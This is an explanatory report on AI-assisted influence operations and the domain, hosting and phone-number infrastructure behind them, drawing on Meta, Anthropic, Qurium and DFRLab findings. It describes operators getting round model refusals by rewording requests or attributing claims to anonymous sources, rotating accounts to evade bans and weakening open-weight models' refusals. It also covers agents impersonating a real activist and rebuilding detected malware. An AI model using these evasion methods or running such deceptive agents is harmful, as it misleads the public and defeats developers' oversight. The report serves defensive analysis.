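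None of this defeated Meta's usual detection methods, which rely on accounts' behavior, technical traces and connections to one another. For example, a network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria used language models to write unique articles for fake local news sites, but one group of its accounts posted identical narratives within a very short time, which suggested that a script controlled them.

This evidence is biased because Meta can only report on the networks it found. An operation whose agents varied their wording and timing well enough to avoid detection would be missing from the sample. Meta expects that defenders' advantage will probably not last indefinitely, and that scale and speed of adaptation may soon matter more than content quality.

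### Instruction files and human editors

Anthropic's 2026 report, which covers people who used Claude, identifies a trend away from individual prompts and toward persistent instruction files. An operator writes down the campaign's doctrine, approved sources and words to avoid, and the model reads the file at the start of each session. Anthropic found such files reused almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. The people producing content did not need to coordinate or even know one another, because they all used the same instructions. One operator was preparing a course to teach the method.

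The most developed example involved at least four people working for media outlets of the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group. They shared an AI agent platform that kept long-term memory files in each workspace, so the agent could keep producing content without a person directing every session. They also had the agent study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then hold live conversations with that activist's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise AI was involved.

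This agent had more independence than a writing assistant, but people still supervised the operation. A committee approved material, and correctors passed drafts to managers. Anthropic considers central direction likely but could not verify how much control the organisation had.

People also made the important decisions in other operations. The Russian-speaking operator behind the radio scripts in the Central African Republic chose the subjects and talking points and did most of the planning offline before using Claude. The operator also had Claude score staff articles and recommend whom to dismiss. Russian state media workers used Claude much like a sub-editor, in newsrooms that already had professional editors. Three Iranian propaganda institutions had Claude draft doctrine manuals and campaign plans. An official at one described the role of Iran's cultural attachés as "not to be the narrator,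 but the director".

Anthropic mostly documents AI making a small staff more productive. It cannot rule out greater autonomy elsewhere, because an operator who wanted agents to run everything would have good reason to avoid a company that monitors its customers.

The report's clearest case of agents arranging infrastructure is an espionage operation. A Russian-speaking operator, whose methods and targets Anthropic considers consistent with Russian state espionage, built workflows that researched and registered domains and set up servers to send phishing emails. The operator stepped in mainly to refine the instructions. Other agents monitored whether security products detected the operation's malware and rebuilt it when it was detected. The Port Ansel contractor could similarly automate naming, hosting and replacing the *Gazette*.

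### What a model developer can see and stop

A social media company usually sees an operation once its posts are circulating, but an AI company may see it earlier, while the operator is choosing targets, planning and writing. Anthropic says this often lets it intervene before an operation gets going. It can refuse a request, ban the account, build detection based on the operator's habits and warn other companies. Meta found the Russian network with the invented think tank after reviewing information from OpenAI.

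An AI developer can't see what happens to content after it leaves its service, so Anthropic has to rely on public sources and other companies to learn whether anyone posted or read the material. Outsiders also sometimes spot an operation first. Anthropic began its internal review of the Central African case after a tip from investigators at All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group. The French agency had already published thousands of articles by the time Anthropic banned it.

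Operators also work around refusals. When Claude would not name real people in the Central African Republic as militants, the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. The firm behind the Malaysian account platform reworded requests in milder language and kept building. Operators evade bans too. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 accounts, and Anthropic expects further attempts to return.

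Instruction files let operators do more of the planning offline, where a developer cannot see it, but a file that hundreds of sessions reuse almost verbatim also gives the developer a distinctive pattern to search for. After a ban, the operator can still give the file to another company's model or to an open-weight one, because it is ordinary text.

With an open-weight model, the developer loses even this limited view. Meta says it protects its own AI products by training models to refuse certain requests, filtering what users ask and what the model answers, and monitoring for suspicious patterns of use. The filters and monitoring are part of the service Meta operates, so they do not cover an operator who runs an open-weight model privately. Only the trained refusals remain, and people can modify a downloaded model to weaken them.

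Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told The New York Times that open models allow a new level of autonomy, since no company can shut them down. An operator still needs computers, and if those are rented, the supplier could refuse service. But the supplier would first have to find out what the customer was using them for, and many companies rent out suitable machines.

Intervening at the model can still expose careless operators who use closed models and slow them down, and it keeps some of them from using the strongest of those models.

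### A simulated campaign with thousands of agents

Neither Meta nor Anthropic can measure whether these campaigns change opinions. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but whether they affect public opinion remains an open question. *IO Factory* (August 2026) approaches the problem with a simulation that can run a campaign with and without its operators.

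The simulated platform has accounts, followers, feeds, posts and likes. Some AI agents play "civilians", the ordinary members of the public, while others play operators who pose as ordinary users and push a message. A hidden manager follows the campaign's progress and sends the operators private guidance. The campaign has ten phases: reconnaissance, narrative design, infrastructure, content production, laundering (relaying material through other accounts), integration into wider conversations, amplification, absorption, adaptation and evaluation.

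Each civilian has a score from 0 to 10 for an attitude, such as trust in public institutions. When a civilian encounters a post, a language model acting as judge rates its relevance, direction and persuasiveness, along with its own confidence in the reading. A fixed rule converts the result into a change in the score:

change = persuasiveness × trust in the source × the civilian's readiness to update × a discount for repetition × the update rate for that attitude × direction × the judge's confidence

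Because the terms multiply, a post from a source that the civilian does not trust at all has no effect.

Olejnik and colleagues ran each simulation twice, once with operators and once without, and compared the average changes. They call the difference directional lift. If average trust fell by 0.4 points with operators and 0.1 without them, a campaign to reduce trust would have a lift of 0.3.

Each main experiment used 13 pairs of runs with 10,000 civilians, and added 1,000 operators to the active run in each pair. One campaign promoted both trust in Russia and eating insects, and produced lifts of 0.130 and 0.132. Another aimed to reduce trust in public institutions and produced a lift of 0.336. All three results were statistically significant but small on a ten-point scale. A separate run with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators tested only whether the system could work at that size.

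Statistical significance here means that the effect was consistent across simulated runs, not that real people would respond similarly. Olejnik and colleagues say they are not estimating real-world persuasion. The judge is a language model, and results may vary with the model. Some change in the simulated civilians' views was also close to guaranteed, because under the update rule, a relevant, persuasive post from a trusted source changes a civilian's mind. The simulation is more useful for comparing assumptions, for example by changing how a feed selects posts while keeping everything else the same.

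The experiments used Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, to play the civilians, operators and manager. So a downloadable model can keep a thousand coordinated personas active, at least in a controlled setting. But the setup favors the operators. There is one operator for every ten civilians, a ratio that few real campaigns could match outside a small community. The platform also supplies the operators' accounts, and the simulation has no security team. It therefore cannot show whether agents could get 1,000 accounts past a phone check, or how long those accounts would last on a platform that was trying to remove them.

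## Domains and redirect chains

Platforms can delete posts and accounts, so many influence operations keep their articles on their own websites. If a post is deleted, the article stays online and other accounts can link to it. The *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) from DomainTools, a company that tracks domain registrations, gives this as one reason why Doppelganger, the Russian operation that imitates newspapers, sends readers to its own sites.

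A domain can also supply a false identity. Doppelganger registered washingtonpost.pm to pass for washingtonpost.com. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Germany Targeted by the Pro-Russian Disinformation Campaign “Doppelgänger”* mentions dozens of clones of mainstream media sites. In another DomainTools study, *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* (2026), about 60 percent of 48 Doppelganger domains copied a real news brand. Others belonged to invented outlets, like the *Port Ansel Gazette*.

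Front domains have a different job: they keep links working after a platform blocks the address of the real site.

### Who can switch off a domain

Each domain ending, such as .com, is run by a single company, the registry, which controls which server each name leads to, according to a US Justice Department affidavit. Either the registry or the registrar that sold the name can disable it. The address then stops working everywhere, but the server and its articles remain intact.

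A court can order a registry or registrar to take down a domain if it has jurisdiction over the company. TorrentFreak's *Piracy Domains Seized By US Because Verisign & GoDaddy Are American* describes a case involving music sites. For the .com names, the order required Verisign, the registry in Virginia, to point them at a server for seized sites. Two other names ended in .co and .ws, whose registries are in Colombia and Samoa, so the authorities went through an American registrar instead. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the domain name system, published *Guidance for Preparing Domain Name Orders, Seizures & Takedowns* (2012) to help officials write orders that registries and registrars can carry out promptly.

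A social media platform needs no court order to block links to a domain, but the block covers only its own services.

### Doppelganger's four steps

Qurium, a Swedish digital forensics nonprofit, monitored Doppelganger's infrastructure for nine months. Its report, *Exposing The Evil Empire of Doppelganger Disinformation* (2024), describes how clicking a Doppelganger link on X sent the browser through three addresses before it reached an article, usually too quickly for the reader to notice.

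1. **Front domain.** The address in the post had no visible connection to news. It forwarded the browser immediately.
2. **Intermediary.** A second domain received visitors from many front domains and forwarded them again.
3. **Visitor filter.** A server running Keitaro, commercial software for tracking advertising campaigns, decided what each visitor would see.
4. **Final site.** Visitors whom the filter accepted reached the fake article.

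Doppelgänger's filter hid the operation from people who might report it. According to BayLfV's *Interne Details zu russischer Desinformationskampagne „Doppelgänger“*, a study by Bavaria's domestic intelligence service, the filter checked visitors' location, language settings and browser, and turned away addresses on lists of known bots. In one example from DFRLab's *The Russian influence operations targeting the 2024 US elections* (2024), American readers who followed certain links reached a fake Fox News site, while others saw a blank page. A moderator in Dublin who checked the link might conclude that it was broken.

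Doppelganger used far fewer domains in the middle of this chain than at the front.

| Step | Number found by Qurium | What removing one does |
|---|---|---|
| Front domain | About 1,000 for every 50 intermediaries | Breaks the posts that contain that address |
| Intermediary | About 50 for every 1,000 front domains | Breaks about 20 front domains on average, until the operator redirects them |
| Visitor filter | Four domains on one server | Removing the server stops all traffic from X, until the operator sets up another |
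| Final site | 13 sites promoted in one month | Removes one fake newspaper, until the operator copies it to a new address |

A platform that blocks front domains one by one has to find 1,000 addresses. If it instead blocks any link that leads to one of 50 known intermediaries, it can also stop front domains it has never seen. The filter gives the operator little protection because it acts at the third step. An automated checker that ends up on a blank page has already passed through the front domain and the intermediary.

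There are fewer intermediaries to target, but they may not be hard to replace. The operator controls the front domains and can point them at a new intermediary without buying more. Qurium also saw the operators move intermediaries frequently between hosting companies. The benefit of targeting intermediaries therefore depends on how quickly the platform finds each new one, and its checker has to keep following links for as long as the operation lasts.

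The filter was an even narrower chokepoint. BayLfV found two filter servers, one for X and one for Facebook, on infrastructure that had been in use for 14 months. On 11 July 2024, the day Qurium published its report, someone logged in to the Facebook server after several attempts with wrong usernames and passwords, then copied the entire system. The login came from an address previously used only to manage the X campaign. BayLfV infers that the operators were in a hurry because they expected the hosting company to cut them off. Both servers have since gone offline.

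Publicity about this step evidently worried the operators more than losing a front domain would have. But they had a backup, and the operation was still running in September.

The filter servers' databases also gave investigators a record of each campaign and the visitors who clicked, which no front domain could have provided. From these databases, BayLfV counted 317 uses of the fake *Spiegel* site and found that the first recorded visitor was regularly at a Russian address, apparently an operator testing the link. Such evidence would support Innes's argument for sometimes watching a network before removing it.

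### The seizures of September 2024

On 4 September 2024, two months before the presidential election, the US Justice Department announced the seizure of 32 Doppelganger domains. The department said that the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Russian public relations firm, and two other organisations had used them under the direction of Russia's Presidential Administration.

Some of the people and companies behind the domains were under US sanctions, so using US-based domains for their benefit broke sanctions law, and paying for the infrastructure broke money laundering law. The sites that imitated newspapers also infringed trademarks. These legal grounds did not require a court to decide whether the articles were false.

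DFRLab's *Doppelganger websites persist one month following US government seizures* (2024) identified twelve replacement sites. Most had appeared within 24 hours, and the operators had registered some of them seconds apart. They kept the seized names and changed the endings. For example, 50statesoflie.com returned as 50statesoflie.cc.

DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, then counted articles by date using the sites' public lists of pages and found that the operation had continued to publish at about the same rate. The largest site, Reliable Recent News, held more than 31,000 articles, many of them versions of the same text in different languages. The replacements shared Google Analytics account numbers with the seized sites, which ties them to the same operators.

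Twelve is a minimum, because DFRLab did not establish that the other seized sites had disappeared for good, and the operators could have replaced some of them under harder-to-recognise names. In November 2024, the German research centre CeMAS (2024) found that the campaign was continuing despite countermeasures.

Doppelganger replaced its seized domains about as quickly as the booters did. The booters' new sites attracted far fewer visits, but comparable figures for Doppelganger are missing. DFRLab found no evidence of widespread engagement with Doppelganger's replacement sites on social media, and X had suspended many of the accounts associated with them. There is no equivalent measurement from before September, so it is unclear whether the seizures reduced Doppelganger's readership, which may already have been small.

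The seizures interrupted Doppelganger's publishing for about a day. The affidavit also made public the operators' internal meeting notes and project proposals.

### A halt, a return and several smaller campaigns

By late 2024, according to Meta, Doppelganger's advertisements on its services were images with a little text and no links, an approach Meta calls "memes to nowhere". The operators may have dropped the links because platforms kept blocking them, or because an image can deliver a slogan without a website and is simpler to make than a fake newspaper.

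In late January 2026, this activity stopped suddenly for more than a month. It resumed in March with the same methods but a new target, Hungary, which was about to hold an election. In late May, the operation returned to its usual audiences in France and Germany, but not to its former audience in Israel.

Meanwhile, SDA and ANO Dialog started several smaller campaigns. One SDA network of 21 accounts and Pages, with about 1,300 followers, promoted two invented news sites aimed at the EU and Ukraine, again using redirects and filtering visitors by location. In the United States, a campaign that included ANO Dialog instead placed favourable articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential representative, on existing news sites that accept payment for coverage. It also promoted genuine Reuters and Politico articles about him.

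Meta does not explain the January halt or claim credit for it. The return to work on Hungary suggests that the client's priorities mattered. *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, by gnidaproject, a research group that tracks Russian operations, reports that SDA had drawn up a plan to keep Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, in power. The leak also includes questions that a Presidential Administration official wanted the men behind SDA's operations to answer after hackers stole their files in 2024, including whether they worked for foreign intelligence. Nothing connects that inquiry to the halt, but it shows that an operation can face trouble from its own client as well as from its opponents.

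Meta attributes the split into smaller campaigns to years of defensive pressure. This is plausible because Meta was blocking most of the original advertisements before anyone saw them, which would have given the operators a reason to change tactics. But Meta has an interest in that explanation, and a client that wanted to influence several countries would also have needed several campaigns. The domain seizures are an even weaker explanation, since the split became visible more than a year after them.

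### Blocking domains before anyone uses them

An anti-fraud operation in Taiwan had better results by acting earlier. Scammers imitated the parcel-delivery pages of well-known convenience stores to defraud online buyers and sellers. They ran harmless-looking Pages about shopping deals and sent a link by private message to anyone who responded. Whenever Meta blocked a domain, they registered a slightly altered one.

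Meta began checking newly registered domains against the naming patterns of the imitated brands, to block lookalikes before anyone received the link. It blocked more than 10,000 domains in all and shared them with other companies so they could block them too. Meta also used the domains to find thousands of accounts and other assets promoting the scam.

The 10,000 domains include some that scammers had already used, and Meta does not say how many it caught before scammers used them or estimate how much fraud it prevented. Its blocks left the domains working outside its services. Meta notes that the domains came from "a handful of registrars who can deny them at the source". If those registrars had refused to register them, they would have protected people on every platform.

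The same method would work against Doppelganger's clones. DomainTools found that the operators repeatedly doubled or dropped a letter in a newspaper's name, added a word such as "today", or changed the ending. It recommends watching the public logs of new security certificates, which websites need for encrypted connections, because a new site often obtains one before its operators promote it. Neither check would flag the *Port Ansel Gazette*, because its name does not resemble that of an existing newspaper.

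### What registrars could do

Registrars could look more closely at customers who order many domains at once. Doppelganger bought domains in bursts, and *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment et al., 2026) notes that close registration times may indicate central coordination. But legitimate customers also buy in bulk. Companies register variants of their own names to keep them from impostors, and firms that trade or "park" unused domains hold large numbers of them. Qurium found that some of Doppelganger's front domains ran through a commercial parking service. A short delay and an identity check would be reasonable for new customers who place large orders, but refusing them outright would block many legitimate customers.

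A narrower check would have few such drawbacks. All twelve replacements that DFRLab found reused the names of seized sites, and eleven used the same registrar, Namecheap. Registrars could have caught all twelve by holding any order that matched a recently seized name for human review. The operators would then have had to choose unfamiliar names or find a registrar that did not run the check.

The operators could have switched registrars without much difficulty. CircleID's *A DNS Investigation of the 32 Doppelganger Websites* reports that the seized domains came from ten registrars, 14 of them from Namecheap. DomainTools found no dominant registrar in its larger set of domains. A check by one registrar would mostly send the orders to others, so it would have to become a rule shared across registrars.

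Since April 2024, ICANN's contracts have required registrars and registries to act on good evidence that a domain is involved in malware, phishing or a few related kinds of technical abuse. A fake newspaper that steals no passwords usually falls outside this list, and ICANN's bylaws bar it from regulating what websites publish. The contracts cover only generic endings such as .com and .media, while countries set the terms for their own. The endings that DFRLab lists for Doppelganger's replacement sites, .cc, .co, .pw and .so, are all country codes, so the change took those sites outside ICANN's abuse rules. DFRLab does not suggest that the operators chose them for this reason.

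The EU's NIS2 Directive requires registries and registrars to collect accurate contact details, verify them and answer lawful requests for them within 72 hours. This helps investigators find the customer if the details are genuine, but the directive does not require anyone to suspend a site. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, registrars must respond to official orders concerning illegal content but have no general duty to monitor their customers. A copied trademark may justify such an order, while a misleading article about a container terminal usually would not.

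Faster suspension would help most in the days before a vote, when a replacement site has little time to find readers. It also carries the greatest risk to lawful speech. Suspending a domain removes everything on the site and can disable its email addresses. A registrar earns little from each customer, so if it faces penalties for acting too slowly, its safest choice is to suspend first. Courts make mistakes too. In 2010, US authorities seized the domain of Dajaz1, a hip-hop blog, over alleged copyright infringement, then returned it a year later without bringing charges. Identity checks are a problem for exiles and anonymous critics, who may have good reason to keep their names out of a company's records.

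As a workable compromise, registrars could quickly suspend sites that copy a real outlet or reuse a seized name, with a person deciding any appeal within a day or two. Invented outlets like the *Gazette* would stay online unless a court ordered otherwise, so residents would have to rely on platforms, reporters and researchers to expose them.

### After agents take over the paperwork

Doppelganger automated some of its work, but BayLfV's data suggest that employees set up its campaigns by hand, mostly during office hours. The Russian-speaking spy whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-20006 had already automated more, using AI workflows to register domains and set up phishing servers. This activity targeted more than 20 organisations, and public reporting links it to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

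Agents probably would not speed up replacement much, since people already managed it within a day, but they could make replacements harder to recognise. Investigators linked Doppelganger's new sites to the old ones because the operators reused names, registered domains in quick succession and copied their analytics accounts. These shortcuts save labour. If agents made labour almost free, operators could build every site separately, which would make both the check for seized names and investigators' usual methods less effective.

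Some operations already treat websites as disposable. Gnidaproject reports that since 2025 Storm-1516, another Russian operation, has generally built a separate site for each false story. For larger campaigns it built networks, with 100 fake media sites for Germany's 2025 election and at least 175 sites for Moldova's. Seizing a site made for one story achieves little once the story has spread.

An agent can't create a domain that already has a history. Registration dates are generally public, so a site that claims decades of local reporting looks suspicious if its domain is a week old. An operator can buy an older domain, but it is harder to acquire readers who know a site and return to it, and losing the domain can mean losing them too. For example, someone else now controls rrn.world, Doppelganger's early hub, and it hosts an investigation exposing the agency behind the operation, so readers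 who follow old links to Russian propaganda find that instead.

For operators who need credibility quickly, the scarce resource is space on a site that people already trust. The campaign for Dmitriev paid for that space, so registrars had no fake domain to suspend. Doppelganger's image advertisements did not use a website. Domains are therefore not a chokepoint, because operators can replace them within a day and some no longer need them.

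## Hosting providers and networks

The 2024 domain seizures did not affect Doppelganger's servers, so the operators only had to register new domains. To remove the articles, someone has to act against the companies that keep the servers online.

### From a rented server to the address registry

The *Port Ansel Gazette* sits on a server that the contractor rents from a hosting company. Readers can reach it only if a network announces to the rest of the internet that it can route traffic to the server's IP address. Such a network is called an autonomous system and has its own number. Large hosting companies run their own networks, while smaller ones often resell space on another company's.

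Most autonomous systems pay a larger network, called an upstream carrier, to connect them to the rest of the internet. Their IP addresses come from a registry, which in Europe is RIPE NCC, a membership organisation based in the Netherlands. RIPE NCC allocates blocks of addresses to member firms, which pass them on to customers, sometimes through several intermediaries.

A hosting company can delete the *Gazette* without affecting its other customers, but a carrier that disconnects an autonomous system takes every site on it offline.

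Bulletproof hosts exploit these layers. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) lists features that protect them, including layers of resellers, frequent moves and relationships with upstream networks. A bulletproof host that resells an ordinary company's servers risks losing them, but one that runs its own autonomous system and controls its own IP addresses can ignore complaints until a carrier cuts it off.

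Virtualine, one such host, boasted on a hacking forum that it had "ignored more abuse than your last three therapists" (Martin, 2026, *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering*). According to the US Justice Department, it also promised that after a police request it would move a customer to another shell company and switch the server back on. The FBI seized Virtualine's own domain in October 2026, which took its website offline. *The Criminal Host Sold a Recovery Plan* (Wes, 2026) suggests judging such a disruption by whether the host can still restore a known customer, because a brand's disappearance is little proof that the disruption worked.

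### The providers behind Doppelganger

Qurium traced who hosted each step of Doppelganger's redirect chain. In May and June 2024 it analysed 1,500 front domains, and more than half led to one provider, whose network was called Evil Empire. A single company that accepted Bitcoin hosted most of the intermediaries. The visitor filter for X ran on a server in Finland rented from Hetzner, a mainstream German host. One Malaysian company hosted 11 of the 13 fake news sites, and Hostinger, a Lithuanian firm, hosted the other two in Singapore.

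Evil Empire belonged to a cluster of 20 autonomous systems around Aeza, a Russian host with servers in Frankfurt. Together they announced about 100,000 IP addresses, which Qurium estimated were worth €5 million and would lease for about €50,000 a month. Aeza's own networks held about half of the addresses, and two related networks, GIR and GCS, held another third.

The cluster looked more varied than it was. Newly formed British companies fronted many of the networks. One autonomous system went through nine names in less than a year, and one organisation gave the registry "bla bla bla 4444" as its address. Members of the cluster passed IP address blocks to one another when a network got a bad reputation. Qurium could still connect the networks through these transfers, a few shared suppliers of IP addresses and a common carrier, the German company aurologic.

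Criminals used the same servers. In June 2024, the IP address that served most of the front domains was also distributing malware, which gives authorities grounds to act against the provider regardless of the articles' content.

The cluster also had routes to the internet besides Aurologic. Aeza also bought capacity from a Czech carrier, and when Evil Empire added new addresses in June 2024, it connected them through Aeza instead.

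### Sanctions on Stark Industries

Stark Industries, a hosting company registered in Britain two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, was a major source of attacks on European targets. The EU sanctioned it and its two Moldovan owners on 20 May 2025 for enabling Russian operations, including information manipulation. Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* (2025) uses RIPE's records to reconstruct what the company did around that date.

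| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | Stark moves most of its Russian address blocks to UFO Hosting, a Moscow company founded in February |
| 8 May | Radio Free Europe's Moldovan service reveals the planned sanctions, citing a leaked EU document |
| 13–16 May | A new Moldovan entity, PQ Hosting Plus, appears in RIPE's records and takes over Stark's autonomous system |
| 20 May | The EU announces the sanctions |
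| 29 May | Stark's parent company says everything now belongs to THE.Hosting, run by the Dutch company WorkTitans |
| 24 June | WorkTitans gets a new autonomous system |

Displacement began before the measure took effect. By 20 May, RIPE's records already listed another holder for Stark's main network. Recorded Future found no significant or lasting disruption, although the rebranding left traces in the registry records of PQ Hosting Plus, UFO Hosting and WorkTitans, which all led back to one email address.

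KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a security news site, reports that Stark reached the internet mainly through two companies, the Moldovan PQ Hosting and the Dutch MIRhosting, and that the EU sanctions targeted only PQ Hosting, leaving the MIRhosting connection open. WorkTitans then connected solely through MIRhosting. Recorded Future, however, reads the EU's text as mentioning PQ Hosting without listing it as sanctioned.

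GreyNoise, a security company that runs decoy systems, saw activity shift from the old network to WorkTitans between August and November 2025. In *Sanctioned, Seized, Still Scanning*, ELLIO, another such company, reported more than two million scanning sessions a month from the new network at the end of that year. Scanning means probing other computers for weaknesses, so it shows that a host is operating but doesn't measure propaganda. ELLIO notes that the scanners and the disinformation operators may be separate customers.

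### Arrests and seized servers

On 18 May 2026, Dutch investigators arrested two men connected with WorkTitans and MIRhosting and seized more than 800 servers. The charge was making economic resources available to sanctioned entities, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). The sanctions therefore had some delayed value, because they gave the Dutch a crime to investigate when the host reappeared under a new name. MIRhosting's founder, one of the arrested men, denies evading sanctions and says the hardware and customers had moved to WorkTitans before the sanctions appeared.

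The network kept operating after the raid. ELLIO's decoys logged 20 attacking addresses on the day of the seizure, 28 the next day and 32 the day after. Seizing servers does not cancel a network's number or addresses, so any remaining machines can keep using both. MIRhosting said it had paused its services to WorkTitans, but ELLIO still found 484 of the network's address blocks online on 26 May, so either the pause was partial or another carrier was available.

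There were also signs of real damage. About a third of the address ranges that ELLIO had recently seen in use had gone offline by 26 May, and none had reappeared under another network. By late October, *Bulletproof Hosting Watch* (kevlar-agent, 2026), a weekly report written by an AI agent from sensor data, counted only 31 sessions from WorkTitans's main network in a week. Its sensors differ from ELLIO's, so the totals aren't directly comparable, but the network was nearly inactive.

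Check Point, a security company, infers that the seizure probably disrupted three Iranian espionage groups at once, because all three used WorkTitans, but it does not measure how long they took to recover. One of the groups already rotated among several hosts, so it probably lost the least. Intel 471 reports that small newcomers are replacing the dominant bulletproof hosts, which suggests that customers can find another host.

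### Sanctions on Aeza

The United States sanctioned the hosting provider Aeza in July 2025. On 20 July, the security company Silent Push saw Aeza's IP addresses begin to move to a network run by Hypercore, a British company. The US and Britain sanctioned Hypercore as Aeza's front about four months later, in November, as the law firm Willkie (2025) describes. They also named Aeza's new director and a man accused of setting up new companies and payment methods for Aeza.

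The American order barred Americans from dealing with Aeza, but the main companies carrying Aeza's traffic were European. In November 2025, Recorded Future (2025) reported that aurologic was still carrying traffic or providing data centre services for many high-risk hosts, including Aeza and Virtualine.

Qurium's *Sanctioned, Still Connected* returned to Aeza in October 2026. The infrastructure it traced had grown from 6,400 addresses to 137,000 in four years, according to *Семь бед — один ребрендинг* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the findings. Most of those four years came before the sanctions, so we cannot infer from the growth how much faster Aeza might have expanded without them. The growth does show that the sanctions failed to dismantle the business.

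By Wes's test, neither set of sanctions stopped the host from serving its customers. The Dutch operation did more, apparently because it combined arrests with the loss of machines. Such a raid is possible only where police can reach both a suspect and a data centre, and it can harm bystanders. THE.Hosting's customers received a notice that their data was lost and could not be recovered.

### GTG-54002: 70 newsrooms on one deployment

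An operation that publishes ordinary-looking news may never need a bulletproof host. One such network, GTG-54002, which Anthropic traced to the French advertising agency LKM Company, exposed itself without any pressure on its supplier.

The agency registered the domains for about 70 fake news outlets within ten weeks in mid-2025. Each outlet had a matching account on X, and its articles carried the bylines of fictional journalists. Most of the roughly 250 commenting accounts were created in June and July 2025, and many had AI-generated profile pictures.

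The agency used Claude to mass-produce articles. Every request specified the same output format, length limits and three or four links to other articles on the site, to raise its search ranking. Some articles were original and others were biased rewrites of real reporting. The network gave the same story opposite political slants for different audiences, or added politics to a story that had none. It produced at least 8,913 articles, aimed mainly at the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

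Congo was a particular focus of the sites, which carried 318 articles about it. These typically supported the Congolese government's position on mineral deals and the conflict with Rwanda. Anthropic suspects that one or more customers had a stake in that conflict, but could not identify them and found no evidence that a government directed the work.

The agency published and managed all 70 newspaper sites as a single deployment on shared infrastructure. This is efficient for a small team, but it also meant that investigators who identified the deployment could connect every site to one operator account, however independent the sites looked to readers. Anthropic has published the deployment's identifier so that other companies can search for it.

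Publication times also exposed the network. On 11 September 2025, its sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

The Port Ansel contractor would face the same choice. Putting the *Gazette* on the same installation as fake newspapers for five other clients would save work, but a reporter who exposed one of those papers could also find the *Gazette*.

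### Did strikes on Yandex silence Russian bots?

Between 7 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres owned by Yandex, the Russian technology company. The strikes looked like a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that lets them compare before and after. If Russian influence operations relied on those data centres, their accounts should have stopped posting.

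Soon after the Yandex strikes, posts on X claimed that Russian bot activity had fallen in communities supporting Donald Trump, the German party AfD and the British party Reform UK. Six of the posts drew 6.3 million views in total. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* checked the claims against the company's maps of online communities and found no notable decline.

The most cited chart showed automated traffic from Yandex's network falling to 0.4 percent of its recent peak. Most of that traffic comes from Yandex's search crawler, which stops whenever Yandex goes offline. The chart did not count social media accounts. One popular version placed Reform UK's logo beside the chart, which contained no data about the party.

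Graphika counted 40,365 posts in AfD-related communities on Sunday 11 October, 4 percent fewer than the 42,040 a week earlier. This fall is not good evidence that the strikes had an effect, because the Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38 percent over the previous 11 weeks. The number of active accounts also barely changed, from 1,037 to 1,022.

LetsData, which monitors disinformation, examined Russia-linked bot networks directly and found that they kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes (Vivdych, 2026).

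Graphika's figures do not rule out a small effect, because a large community could lose a few dozen fake accounts without its totals leaving their normal range. Holnburger (2026), in *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?*, also considers the viral charts misleading but argues that the strikes could still have consequences. DiResta (2026), in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*, notes that shrinking access to data makes such claims harder to check.

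In 2024, Qurium found Doppelganger's infrastructure in Germany, Finland, Malaysia and Singapore. A fire at Yandex would not have affected any of it, so there was little reason to expect a dramatic result. Before treating an outage as a natural experiment, researchers need evidence that the operation used the facility that failed.

### Agents, carriers and computing power

AI agents could make GTG-54002's mistake less common. Renting 70 small servers costs little, and an agent could do the extra work of managing each site separately, with its own supplier and design. The suspected Russian spy's automated phishing servers show that part of this work can already be automated. Investigators would then have to rely more on patterns that hosting doesn't affect, such as synchronised articles and accounts created in the same few weeks. Agents could learn to vary those too, but the operator would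 still have to pay every supplier.

AI agents would speed up the paperwork bulletproof hosts need to form a company and register a network, but the gain would be limited because Aeza and Stark already did this within weeks. Agents can't create unused IP addresses, which Qurium values at about €50 each, or make a carrier accept a notorious customer. Carriers are therefore the hardest part of a bulletproof host's business to replace. Regulators could require carriers to investigate repeated, well-documented abuse by a client network and to check a new client's previous names before connecting it. Disconnection should be a late step because it also cuts off the client's lawful customers.

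This would do more against malware than against influence operations. Doppelganger hosted its visitor filter and two of its fake newspapers with mainstream companies, and many hosts would see nothing wrong with the *Gazette*. Operations need hosting, but so many firms sell it that losing one host rarely disrupts an operation for long.

An operator that runs its own open-weight model also needs computing power, but the amounts are small enough to make it hard to control. The model used in the *IO Factory* simulation has 31 billion parameters. Compressed to four bits per parameter, it takes up about 16 gigabytes and fits on one high-end consumer graphics card. If such a card produced 20 words a second, it could write 8,913 articles of 1,000 words in just over five days. Agents that browse, plan and revise need far more computing power, but even a hundredfold increase would keep ten cards busy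 for less than two months.

Companies that rent out graphics processors would struggle to tell an influence operation that only needs to run a modest model from a small software firm, and an operator who didn't want to answer questions could buy the processors instead. Limits on computing power are therefore not a usable control on such operations, though they may matter for training the most advanced models.

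## Phone numbers and SIM farms

An operator can rent a server almost anywhere, but only a telephone company can issue a working phone number. Platforms take advantage of this by requiring a texted code for each new account, so the Port Ansel contractor needs 200 numbers of its own or the use of other people's for a few minutes each. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the main study of the trade in these codes, calls the dependence on numbers a choke point.

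### One SIM card, hundreds of platforms

Vendors sell verification codes openly on their websites. The customer picks a platform and a country, and the vendor supplies a number from its SIM farm and passes on the code when it arrives. The customer never handles the SIM. Trend Micro's *Can You Rely on OTPs?* points out that the customer needs access to the phone only once.

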